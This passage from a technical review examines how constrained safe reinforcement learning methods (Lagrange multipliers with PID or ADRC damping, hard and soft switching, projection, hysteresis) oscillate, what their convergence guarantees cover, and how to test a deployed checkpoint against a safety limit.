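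They also explain why momentum, a standard way to speed up neural network training, doesn't fix the problem. Momentum carries part of each past update forward, so the multiplier depends even more on its past updates, when it already depends on them too much. Ordinary momentum is equivalent to νPI with a negative K_P, so it acts as negative friction. In a small classification problem with known correct multipliers, νPI reached them, while gradient ascent, momentum and the popular optimiser Adam kept oscillating or failed to converge even after tuning.

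Another fix, called dual restarts, resets λ to zero as soon as the policy meets the constraint. This prevents λ from staying high for too long, and in the image test it left the layers at most 1.2 points over the limit. But Sohrabi and colleagues object that a reset discards all the information λ has accumulated about the strength of the constraint, and that one noisy measurement can trigger it. The argument against the hard switch is similar.

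Results in safe reinforcement learning are less consistent. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 without. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) for the point that PID updates often do no better than plain ones. *Saute RL*'s test used a K_P of 0.1, whereas Stooke and colleagues' main comparisons used 0.25 and 1. Too little damping could explain the difference in results, although the effect of a given gain depends on how each program scales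 its costs.

### ADRC and the derivative gain

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller meant to depend less on tuning. Its method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the policy's initial cost and approaches the limit smoothly. It also estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to cancel that drift.

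The result simplifies to a PID controller applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a correction for the target's acceleration. The observer gain helps set all three PID gains, and the program recalculates it during training from the measured costs.

The researchers compared the three multipliers on several simulated robots. The table gives the results for four tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. All runs used PPO, a standard algorithm for updating the policy. Each cell shows the share of training episodes over the limit, followed by the average cost.

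| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 89.8%; 84.1 | 85.1%; 69.0 | 50.2%; 34.2 |
| Car, circling | 46.7%; 33.5 | 52.8%; 31.2 | 21.4%; 18.9 |
| Racing car, reaching a goal | 80.9%; 54.2 | 72.3%; 49.0 | 47.1%; 30.1 |
| Racing car, pushing a box | 57.9%; 35.5 | 70.8%; 49.7 | 47.3%; 29.4 |

PID did better than the plain multiplier on both measures in two tasks and worse on both in one. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the proportional term, because the plain multiplier had an integral gain of 0.035 and the PID controller only 0.01. The spring equation predicts slower, larger oscillations at the lower gain, which would offset some of the benefit of damping. The violation rates also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points.

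ADRC had the lowest rates throughout the table, but these rates don't directly measure oscillation. A policy with a constant average cost of 25 could still exceed the limit in about half its episodes. ADRC's lower rates therefore partly reflect lower average costs, and the moving target probably contributes by restraining the cost before it reaches the limit. That restraint can reduce reward during training. On a hopping-robot task with a different policy algorithm, TRPO, ADRC kept the average training cost at 12.0, less than half the limit, and earned an average reward of 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. ADRC's final policy did better than PID's, with a reward of 1,384 compared with 1,038, so restraining the cost during training didn't prevent good performance later.

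In one test of the final policies, a trained car had to circle for a single episode of 5,000 steps while avoiding two walls. It broke the safety rules on 496 steps after training with a plain multiplier, 320 with PID and 132 with ADRC. That is about 99, 64 and 26 per 1,000 steps, the length of a training episode. Only the ADRC figure is close to the limit of 25.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report that PID is very sensitive to its derivative gain. On a box-pushing task, K_D values of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave average costs of 35.3, 46.8, 34.7 and 121.5. The last result is hard to attribute to the derivative term, which almost vanishes at 0.001. That leaves a proportional-integral controller, yet the cost was more than four times the 25.9 that a plain multiplier produced on the same task. The average reward was also close to zero or negative at every setting, so the policies had barely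 learned to push the box. The researchers give no spread across runs for this test, and chance differences may account for much of the pattern.

ADRC also needs tuning. On the box-pushing task, setting one of its gains to 0.1 led to violations in 16% of episodes, while setting it to 1 led to violations in 86%. The rate was 46% for the plain multiplier and 67% for PID. Most of the other ADRC settings tested did better than PID, but the effect of this gain doesn't fit the researchers' claim that ADRC removes trial and error.

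### A separate multiplier for every state

All these methods use one multiplier for the average cost. Some safety requirements must be met in every situation the system may encounter, which calls for a separate multiplier for each situation. There are far too many situations to store these multipliers in a list, so researchers train a neural network that takes a description of a situation and outputs its multiplier.

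Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain why such a network oscillates more than a single number does. A neural network generalises, so an update that raises the multiplier near a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby. As the policy learns to avoid the hazard, training data from that area becomes rare, and the network can stop giving the hazard the high multiplier it needs. Delay and overshoot in one area can therefore spread to others.

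Their method, ALaM, makes two changes:

- It adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss. In each situation the total weight on safety becomes the stored multiplier plus a gain times the current violation, which is proportional control under another name. The gain rises by 1% whenever the average violation is too large, up to a maximum of 5.
- It calculates what each multiplier should be after an update and trains the network to reproduce those values. Earlier methods nudged the network's parameters in the direction of the violation, which can change the multipliers by the wrong amounts.

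The researchers tested ALaM on eight simulated robot tasks with five runs each. A single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID and an existing penalty method reduced the oscillation but often earned less reward, while ALaM kept costs stable and earned high reward. When the researchers kept ALaM's penalty but used the old way of updating the network, the oscillation increased. This suggests that damping alone is not enough when errors in the network contribute to the oscillation.

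Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under two assumptions: performance is concave and the safety cost convex as functions of the policy, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current multipliers. Neural network training doesn't generally satisfy either assumption, so the evidence for convergence in practice comes mainly from the experiments.

### Hard switching and multipliers compared

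The one-parameter example allows a direct comparison at a step size of 0.1, with α = 0.01 for both multipliers and K_P = 0.067 for the damped one.

| | Hard switch | Plain multiplier | Multiplier with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response to a violation | Full safety update | Very small increase in λ | Increase in λ in proportion to the violation |
| Highest w (the limit is 1) | 1.05 | 4.33 | 2.23 |
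| Length of one cycle | 4 updates | About 210 updates | Does not cycle |
| Memory | None | All past violations | All past violations, plus the current one |
| Main settings | Step size, tolerance | α, initial λ | α, K_P, smoothing |

The plain multiplier does badly here, which supports Xu and colleagues' complaint that multipliers respond too slowly. But their CRPO experiments also used a plain multiplier, with a tuned step size but no proportional term, so the results don't show that switching is better than a well-damped multiplier.

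In the example, a damped multiplier can be almost as fast as a hard switch. With α = 1 and K_P = 0.67, w peaks at about 1.15 on the third update after the policy reaches the limit, and then settles. The hard switch peaks closer to the limit but never settles.

In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' robot tests, CRPO violated the constraint heavily on the button-pressing tasks, while PID tended to be too cautious. This isn't a clean comparison of the two rules either, because the PID version, unlike CRPO, could reuse old experience to train its policy, which matters when every method gets the same number of steps.

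Gains that make a multiplier respond faster also make it more sensitive to noise. If measurements of g have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the previous section, the noise moves λ by about 0.02 when K_P is 0.067 and by about 0.2 when K_P is 0.67, while the correct value of λ is only 0.33. Sohrabi and colleagues saw this effect in a classifier that had to give positive predictions at equal rates across demographic groups. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable. With heavy smoothing, νPI reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, against 89% for a plain multiplier, and both ended with a largest violation of around 1.7%. But smoothing averages over past measurements, which brings back some of the delay that the proportional term was meant to remove.

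Multipliers are also harder to set up than a hard switch. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, a high learning rate or initial value for λ can lead to low reward, and low values can lead to violations. The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the correct λ is ten times larger, and the old gains act as if they were ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, and the learning curves then stayed nearly the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales. A hard switch compares only the cost with the threshold, so the reward's scale doesn't affect its decision, although it can affect how far each performance update moves the policy.

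If a designer keeps raising the proportional gain, K_P, to get rid of the slow cycle, the fast one will eventually replace it. Without an integral term, and with the weights rescaled so that safety's share is λ/(1 + λ), a very large K_P acts as a hard switch with zero tolerance, putting almost all the weight on safety as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and none when it is below. Chattering starts well before this extreme. With the unscaled weights of the example and a step size of 0.1, the policy jumps back and forth across the limit once K_P exceeds about 2.2.

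## Do the convergence guarantees cover the checkpoint that is deployed?

The convergence guarantees mostly do not cover the deployed checkpoint. A training run produces a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), and developers usually deploy the last one or choose one by testing. The main theorems about hard switching apply to an average of many policies, or to one drawn at random. Some multiplier methods have guarantees for the last iterate (the final policy), but only under assumptions that neural networks rarely meet.

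### What the switching theorems prove

Upadhyay and colleagues give a short proof for the convex case, in which performance is a concave function of the parameters and the constraint value g is a convex one. Let D be the distance from the starting policy to the best permitted policy, G the greatest length of either gradient, and T the number of updates. They use a tolerance of ε = DG/√T and a step size of η = D/(G√T), and average the parameters of the near-feasible iterates, the policies with g ≤ ε. The averaged policy performs at most ε worse than the best permitted policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many updates.

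The proof tracks the squared distance to the best permitted policy. Each policy's gap is its shortfall in performance if the next update is for performance, or its g if the next update is for safety. Each update reduces the squared distance by at least 2η times the gap, less an overshoot of at most η²G². The squared distance starts at D² and can't go below zero, so the average gap over the run is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, which equals ε. Every safety update has a gap above ε, so the run must include performance updates, and their average gap must be at most ε. Because performance is concave and g is convex, this result for the average of the policies' scores also holds for the score of the averaged policy.

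This argument bounds a sum, which constrains the last term very little. The one-parameter policy from earlier sections, with performance w and g = 3(w − 1), starts at w = 0.05. For an error of 0.1, the theorem prescribes 812 updates with a step size of 0.011. The policy crosses the limit after 86 updates and stays above it, with g repeating the values 0.117, 0.017, 0.050 and 0.084 until training stops, so the final policy is unsafe. The average of the near-feasible iterates is still safe, with g = −0.15, because it includes the long climb from far below the limit.

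The violation in this example is small, and the last iterate can be good even without a guarantee. In Upadhyay and colleagues' tests on random quadratic problems, the last iterate of hard switching converged faster than the theorem's rate.

CRPO's theorems concern a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. CRPO can't rely on averaging parameters instead, because reward is not a concave function of them. Xu and colleagues first prove a result for a policy with a separate parameter for each combination of situation and action. With high probability, the drawn policy's expected reward is within order 1/√T of the best permitted policy's, and its expected cost exceeds the limit by at most the same order.

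The proof shows that when every estimate is accurate, either many policies passed the check, which is enough to control their average reward, or those that passed are on average at least as good as the best permitted policy. The reward bound therefore holds only for the average of the policies that passed. The cost bound holds for each of them, because each has an estimated cost of at most d plus the tolerance, and its true cost can exceed that only by the estimation error.

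The last iterate has neither guarantee. CRPO measures each policy before updating it, so it never measures the policy that the final update produces.

Xu and colleagues also prove a version for two-layer neural networks, with an added error that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving it requires a network 256 times as wide. For convex problems, *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) extends the distance argument to noisy training spread over many devices. The noise adds error terms that shrink with larger batches and more devices, but the argument still bounds a sum over many updates.

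### Violations that cancel

Suppose a language model is allowed to answer at most 5% of harmful requests, and its checkpoints alternate between answering 1% and 9%. The average is 5%, which meets the limit, but every second checkpoint exceeds it.

Two ways of adding up violations treat this run differently. Write g_k for the constraint value of the k-th policy.

- Weak violation is the sum of all the g_k. Here the terms are −4 and +4 percentage points, so the total never exceeds 4, however long training lasts.
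- Strong violation is the sum of max(0, g_k), which ignores the safe policies. Here it grows by 4 points at every second checkpoint and reaches 200 points after 100 checkpoints.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, credit the distinction to Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Efroni and colleagues found that linear programming methods have stronger guarantees than multiplier methods. Multiplier methods scale better to large problems, but until recently their guarantees covered only weak violation. Müller and colleagues argue that the cancellation comes from real oscillation and is not just a weakness of the proofs.

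*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) shows this oscillation in a simulated walking robot with a limit on its height. In a single run, the robot switches between walking normally, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground, which earns little reward. Averaging over several runs makes training appear stable.

A bound on strong violation constrains individual policies much more tightly. Each policy that exceeds the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to the sum, so a total of V allows at most V/ε such policies. If V grows more slowly than the number of policies, their share shrinks towards zero, but the last policy could still be one of them. Only last-iterate convergence, in which the error of the k-th policy goes to zero as k grows, rules that out for long enough runs.

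### Averaging behaviour and averaging weights

Developers could deploy the average itself by keeping all the checkpoints and drawing one at random for each conversation or episode. The expected cost would then be the average of the checkpoints' costs, so the alternating language model would meet its 5% limit exactly. But half of all conversations would go to a checkpoint that answers 9% of harmful requests, and the developers would have to store and serve every checkpoint.

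Averaging the checkpoints' weights gives a single model, but its behaviour is not the average of theirs. Suppose one parameter θ sets the probability of answering a harmful request through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The checkpoints that answer 1% and 9% of harmful requests have θ at −4.60 and −2.31. Averaging these values gives θ = −3.45, and the resulting model answers 3.1% of harmful requests, while the average of the two rates is 5%.

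With hidden units, the result of averaging weights can be much worse. A network that outputs max(0, ax) + max(0, bx) gives the distance of x from zero both when a = 1 and b = −1 and when a = −1 and b = 1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, so the output is zero for every x. A robot that braked whenever this output was large would brake correctly with either original network but never with the averaged one. Checkpoints from one run are usually more alike than these two networks, so averaging them may do less damage, but the convergence theorems don't guarantee that.

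Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a two-state problem in which one action earns the reward but the policy may choose it at most half the time. When they stored the policy as a table, an ordinary multiplier method oscillated but its average converged. When they used a neural network, averaging the parameters no longer worked.

### Turning rotation into convergence

Regularisation and optimistic updates both turn the cycle of multiplier training into an inward spiral.

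Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, analyse both. Their regularised method rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied and penalises large values of λ. A parameter τ sets the strength of both terms. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + ηg),

so a small fraction of λ leaks away each time. (The method also caps λ.) The leak acts as friction, but it introduces an error. In the continuous version of the one-parameter example with α = 0.01, a leak of 1% per unit of time shrinks each swing by about 10% per cycle. To replace what leaks away, however, the policy has to stay over the limit permanently, at g = 0.33.

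The regularisation therefore has to be very weak, so it damps the oscillation slowly. Ding and colleagues prove that the last iterate comes within ε of the best reward and of the safety limit after about 1/ε⁶ updates, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Under this bound, halving the error takes at least 64 times as many updates. They also show that training against a slightly stricter limit can remove the last iterate's remaining violation.

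Müller and colleagues extend the regularised method to several constraints, with a slower rate of 1/ε¹⁰, and to environments that the algorithm has to explore. With exploration, strong violation grows no faster than the number of episodes to the power 0.93. This was the first such result for a primal-dual method, but it is weak because halving the bound on the average violation per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

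Their simulations were more encouraging. In a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the plain multiplier method kept violating the limit, while the regularised one settled. Changing the learning rate changed how fast the plain method oscillated, but not how widely. They tuned the settings by hand because the values from the theorem needed too many episodes to show a benefit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a shrinking safety margin, which keeps total strong violation nearly constant.

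Optimistic updates use a prediction of the next gradient. The simplest version replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. On a circular path, the ordinary gradient points along the tangent, so a step of any length lands outside the circle, and the correction bends the step inwards. In the one-parameter example with simultaneous updates, using optimistic gradients for both w and λ makes the swings shrink by about 9% per cycle instead of growing by about 10%.

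Ding and colleagues' optimistic method reaches an error of ε after a number of updates that grows only as log²(1/ε). The proof assumes exact values for reward and cost, a policy strictly within the limit, a positive chance of starting in every state, and a single optimal pattern of state visits. The rate also depends on constants that vary with the problem. In a small experiment, the optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward, and the regularised one earned slightly less. Both ended within the limit, while an ordinary primal-dual method ended outside it. A PID multiplier also avoided oscillation but earned much less reward. All the methods used the same step size, so the comparison may understate what a tuned PID controller can do.

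Moskovitz and colleagues prove that, in some problems, training never converges if only one of the two updates is optimistic. Changing the multiplier's update and leaving the policy's training algorithm alone is therefore not always enough. In the one-parameter example, the optimistic update adds the latest change in g to λ, which is the same as giving the multiplier a proportional term whose gain equals its learning rate. That gain is 0.001 per update, compared with the 0.067 needed for critical damping. It almost exactly cancels the outward spiral, so the swings stay the same size. A larger proportional gain would damp them without changing the policy's update.

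ReLOAD makes both updates optimistic. It keeps a copy of the previous value network, which estimates future reward and cost, and runs both the previous and current networks on the same data. In a neural network, the previous gradient usually comes from different data, so subtracting it directly would mix real change with sampling noise. Reusing the old gradient worked nearly as well on the two-state problem but fell well behind on larger tasks.

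Moskovitz and colleagues chose five simulated robot tasks on which standard methods oscillate and ran each method eight times. They scored each method by its reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD had the highest final scores, ahead of PID control and training with a fixed multiplier. The height-limited robot learned to walk on its knees, which satisfied the limit and still earned reward. These results are the main support for using ReLOAD with neural networks, because its convergence proof covers only a convex version of the problem.

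### An optimistic method for language models

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Training maximises helpfulness minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and a safety score must stay above a threshold. The algorithm predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses those predictions to update both.

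If training could set the probability of every reply directly, the last iterate would converge to the solution, and the bound on its error would shrink by a constant factor ρ with each update. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin, that the reward scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible reply at least some minimum probability, which is tiny for long replies.

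Li and colleagues prove only that an actual network converges to a neighbourhood of the solution. They assume that each computed update is close to the exact one, and that small parameter changes cause only small changes in the log-probabilities of replies. The bound multiplies the per-update error by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 if ρ is 0.99.

In a toy problem that illustrates the method, the model has two possible replies and is allowed to give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converged and the ordinary one did not. But a linear approximation around the solution suggests that ordinary simultaneous updates would also converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model already damps the oscillation to some extent.

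The full experiment trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 27,000 prompts. Li and colleagues chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version ended within the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version was less safe. But the implementation Li and colleagues describe extrapolates only the multiplier's gradient and trains the policy with standard PPO. According to Moskovitz and colleagues' result, this combination can fail to converge, so the experiment doesn't test the version the theorem covers. It still suggests that a small change to the multiplier's update can help when step sizes are large. Learned reward and safety models scored the final policies, so the results don't establish how people would judge the replies.

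The table compares the guarantees. Its third column gives the order of the number of updates needed to reach an error of ε, leaving out logarithmic factors in the 1/ε⁶ entry.

| Method | Policy covered | Updates needed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switching (Upadhyay and colleagues) | Average of near-feasible iterates | 1/ε² | Convex problem |
| CRPO (Xu and colleagues) | Random draw from those that passed | 1/ε² | Very accurate cost estimates |
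| Regularised multiplier (Ding and colleagues) | Last iterate | 1/ε⁶ | Exact values, one constraint |
| Regularised multiplier (Müller and colleagues) | Last iterate | 1/ε¹⁰ | Exact values |
| Optimistic multiplier (Ding and colleagues) | Last iterate | log²(1/ε) | Exact values, unique pattern of visits |
| Optimistic multiplier (Li and colleagues) | Last iterate | log(1/ε) | Direct control of every reply's probability |

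### Choosing a checkpoint on fresh data

No theorem certifies a particular neural network checkpoint, so developers have to test it. A sensible procedure is to save checkpoints regularly, shortlist some using the training measurements, and test those on data that was not used for training or for the switching decisions.

The training measurements alone are misleading because of selection bias. CRPO uses the same noisy cost estimate to decide when to switch and which policies to add to the list of candidates. A policy is more likely to be added if its cost is underestimated, so the candidates' measured costs are too low on average.

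Suppose that 20 checkpoints all answer 6% of harmful requests and the limit is 5%. Each checkpoint is tested once during training on a new sample of 200 harmful prompts, and passes if it answers at most ten. Each has a 34% chance of passing, so about seven will pass although none should. The passing checkpoints will have an average measured rate of about 4.2%. If the developers choose the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate, that rate will average about 3.1%, roughly half the true rate.

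The bias is smaller when most candidates really are within the limit. In the noisy one-parameter example, about 7% of the policies that passed the check were over the limit. Xu and colleagues' theorem requires very accurate estimates, which keeps the bias small.

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a switching method that draws one sample to decide which kind of update to make and another to calculate the update. Using separate samples keeps errors in the first out of the gradient calculation, but the first sample still determines which policies appear safe, so choosing a checkpoint requires a third sample.

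The final test should also allow for chance. If developers want at most a one-in-twenty chance of accepting a model whose true rate of answering harmful prompts is 5% or more, they can allow at most 4 answers to 200 fresh harmful prompts, a measured rate of 2%. With 2,000 prompts, they can allow 83, or about 4.2%. A larger test set therefore lets them accept models closer to the limit.

Testing several checkpoints on the fresh prompts and keeping whichever passes brings back selection bias. With five candidates, a simple correction is to allow each one a fifth of the total risk of wrongly passing a checkpoint, which lowers the maximum number of unsafe answers from 4 in 200 to 3. The alternative is to choose one candidate in advance and test only that one on the fresh prompts.

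## Which changes to the switching rule reduce the oscillation, and what do they cost?

Soft switching can stop the chattering completely, but the policy then usually settles short of the limit or slightly over it. Hysteresis makes training switch less often but makes the swings larger. Filtering reduces false switches but delays real ones. Smaller steps shrink the swings but slow training.

The one-parameter policy from the earlier sections shows each of these effects. Under the plain hard switch, with g = 3(w − 1) and a step size of 0.1, w cycles between 0.75 and 1.05, with an average of 0.90. Training switches once every two updates on average, and one policy in four is over the limit.

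### Soft switching

A soft switch gives the safety gradient a weight σ between 0 and 1 and gives the performance gradient the remaining 1 − σ. Upadhyay and colleagues prove their convergence result for a weight called the trimmed hinge:

σ = 1 + βg, cut off at 0 and 1.

With zero tolerance, σ rises linearly from 0 at g = −1/β to 1 at the limit. In the example, each update adds 0.1 × (1 − σ) − 0.3σ = 0.1 × (1 − 4σ) to w. So w stops changing when σ is 1/4, the same share that safety updates had under the hard switch. At that point, w = 1 − 0.25/β.

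For β = 1, the resting point is w = 0.75. A policy at 0.85 moves to 0.73, then to 0.754 and 0.749, and soon stops. Each update multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − 1.2β. Once β exceeds about 1.67, this factor is below −1, so the distance grows and the oscillation persists. At β = 2, w moves irregularly between about 0.79 and 0.93. This swing is half that of the hard switch and stays within the limit.

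This policy can therefore settle no closer to the limit than about 0.85. That is worse than the hard switch's average of 0.90, although the policy never breaks the limit. A smaller step size allows a steeper switch, so the policy can settle closer to the limit. The gap must be at least 1.5 times the step size, so with a step size of 0.01 the policy can settle as high as 0.985.

The gap exists because the soft weight depends only on the current measurement, like the proportional term in Stooke and colleagues' PID controller, with no running total to close it. Adding a tolerance of 0.75/β would move the resting point exactly to the limit. But the 0.75 is performance's share of the weight at the solution, and that share depends on the correct multiplier λ*, which designers rarely know in advance.

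The position of the ramp determines which side of the limit the policy settles on. The trimmed hinge reaches full strength at its threshold, so a policy that settles always does so below the threshold. The S-shaped curve from the discussion of rotation is centred on the threshold. In the example, the policy can settle as close as 0.96 with this curve, but it would settle above the limit if λ* were greater than 1. Yu and colleagues describe a third arrangement in multiplier training. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimates are exact. A quadratic penalty on the multiplier replaces the jump with a ramp that starts at the limit, so a policy that needs any safety weight to hold it back must settle above the limit.

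A soft switch also reduces the effect of measurement errors. An error of 0.1 in g changes the soft update by at most 0.04 when β is 1. Under a hard switch, the same error can turn an increase of 0.1 into a decrease of 0.3.

### Hard and soft methods compared

Upadhyay and colleagues' proof does not show an advantage for soft switching. For an error tolerance of ε, it sets β to 2/ε and requires four times as many updates as their proof for the hard switch. With this β, a policy that settles exceeds the limit by between ε/2 and ε.

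Soft switching looks much better in their experiments. They compared four methods on a random convex quadratic problem with ten parameters, using exact measurements and the best constant step size for each method. Two of the methods replace the plain gradient step with a proximal step, which minimises the chosen function plus a penalty for moving far from the current policy. In the one-parameter example, where both functions are straight lines, the two kinds of step are the same. The table gives the exponent α in a fitted curve C/t^α, where t is the number of updates, so a larger α means a faster fall.

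| Method | Exponent for the training loss | Exponent for the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Hard switch | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft switch | 4.5 | 10 |
| Hard switch, proximal step | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Soft switch, proximal step | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The hard methods needed smaller steps to avoid divergence and large oscillations, which partly explains why they were slower.

However, the soft methods in this test used β = 1 with a tolerance of 0.001. At that tolerance, the theorem requires β = 2,000, which is close to a hard switch. Upadhyay and colleagues consider this value very pessimistic and conjecture that a better proof could make β independent of ε. The one-parameter example contradicts this conjecture, at least for the trimmed hinge. In that example, with β = 1, the policy stops about 0.25 short of the best permitted performance, no matter how small the tolerance or how long the training. The exponents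 may therefore partly describe how fast the soft methods converged to policies that are not necessarily the best permitted ones.

### Smoothing other parts of the decision

Some methods switch separately for each step of an episode. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) starts from a rule applied to recorded episodes. If danger occurs after a given step, training at that step reduces risk, and otherwise it pursues the reward. According to the paper, this hard switching makes the gradient noisier. Its method instead weights the two aims by the estimated probability of meeting the danger, so steps shortly before a likely collision receive mostly safety training and steps on an open road mostly performance training.

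Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, smooth a different choice, that of which device's gradient to follow. They train one model across many devices, called clients, and require every client to meet the limit. Their method uses a softmax to give every client a weight that rises exponentially with its violation, instead of following only the gradient of the client with the largest violation. Noise can change which client that is from one round to the next.

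Suppose two clients have constraint values of 0.10 and 0.08, and noise swaps the two readings. Without smoothing, the whole update moves from the first client to the second. With a softmax strength of 10, the first client's weight only falls from 55% to 45%. The weighted average of the constraint values is 0.091, below the true maximum of 0.10, so Luo and colleagues' theorem sets the switching threshold at half the permitted tolerance.

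This method keeps the hard switch between performance and safety. The softmax can prevent jumps between clients, but full-sized updates still push the policy back and forth across the threshold.

A soft switch has a physical parallel in industrial control. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* simulates a gas–liquid separator with two pressure controllers, one set to 70 bar that adjusts a compressor and one set to 71 bar that adjusts the feed valve. When the feed increased, both controllers acted at once and held the pressure near 70.5 bar for a while. With the second controller turned off, the pressure rose to almost 73 bar before falling back. Using both controllers together prevented this overshoot but slowed the increase in feed.

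### Projecting conflicting gradients

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents PCRPO, a modification of CRPO that adds an intermediate mode between performance and safety updates. Two slack values, h⁻ below zero and h⁺ above it, define a band around the limit d:

- When the cost is below d + h⁻, the update follows the reward gradient alone.
- When the cost is inside the band, the update combines both gradients.
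- When the cost is above d + h⁺, the update follows the safety gradient alone.

The combined update depends on the angle between the reward gradient and the direction that lowers the cost. If the angle is 90° or less, PCRPO averages the two. If it is more than 90°, they conflict, and PCRPO first removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, an operation called projection.

The two-parameter example from the discussion of sliding shows how projection works. Performance is w − v²/2 and g is still 3(w − 1). At v = 1, the performance gradient is (1, −1) and the safety direction is (−3, 0). Projection turns the performance gradient into (0, −1), which no longer raises g, and the safety direction into (−1.5, −1.5), which no longer lowers performance. Their average is (−0.75, −1.25). To a first approximation, a step in this direction raises performance and lowers g, so the program does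 not need to alternate between the two goals.

With a step size of 0.1 and a band from w = 0.9 to w = 1.1, a policy that starts at w = 0.95 and v = 1 makes only three pure reward updates. After about 20 updates it has nearly stopped changing, with w at 0.97 and v close to zero, and it has not broken the limit.

The policy stops when its two gradients are exactly opposite, because projection then reduces both to zero. This can happen anywhere in the band. In the one-parameter example, the gradients are always opposite, so the policy stops at the first point it reaches in the band, whether or not that point is within the limit. The width of the band therefore determines how far the final policy can be from the best permitted one.

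The paper's convergence proof does not resolve this problem because it assumes that the reward and safety gradients are not exactly opposite, and at a solution on the limit they are. Under that assumption, the proof shows that a combined update raises a score whose gradient is the sum of these gradients.

The researchers compared PCRPO with CRPO on two simulated robot tasks. In one, a two-legged robot earned reward for walking speed and incurred a cost for joint effort, with a limit of 40 and a slack of 5 on either side. In the other, a humanoid robot had to stand up, with a limit of 1,200 and a slack of 300 on either side. The researchers left safety out of training for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration. PCRPO earned more reward at a lower cost on both tasks.

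These results support PCRPO as a whole, but they don't establish that it oscillates less. The researchers report reward and cost curves but not the number of switches. PCRPO also differs from CRPO in the band and the projection. Inside the band, every combined update tends to lower the cost even when the policy is already within the limit, so part of the safety gain may come from an effective safety margin.

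In further tests on the walking robot, a fixed slack of 20 on either side of the limit made the cost converge to the edge of the band. When the slack shrank gradually to zero, the cost converged to the limit and the reward stayed good. Shrinking the band therefore seems a sensible way to avoid stopping at an arbitrary point, although it brings back a hard switch at the end of training. In another test, PCRPO did better than a version that projected only one of the two gradients.

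PCRPO adds settings to tune, such as the slack below the limit, which ranged from an eighth of the limit to half of it across the tasks with a finite band. The projection also uses the same noisy gradients that it then combines, which can bias the combined direction. The paper's remedy is to estimate rewards and costs more accurately before each update, which takes more computation. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) builds on the same three modes, also to reduce oscillation.

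### Hysteresis

Hysteresis uses a higher threshold to start safety updates and a lower one to stop them. A home thermostat works this way when it turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. *Eureka* (2026), which concerns software that switches between two ways of organising AI agents, gives the usual reason for hysteresis, which is that small estimation errors can cause repeated switching near a single shared threshold. With two thresholds, noise alone cannot keep switching a system whose true value is constant, provided no error is larger than half the gap between them.

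In the one-parameter example, suppose safety updates start when w is above 1 and stop when it is at or below 0.5. Then w cycles through eight values: 1.05, 0.75, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The cycle is twice as long but still has two switches, so the number of switches per update halves. The share of policies over the limit also halves, from one in four to one in eight. But the swing doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and the average w falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

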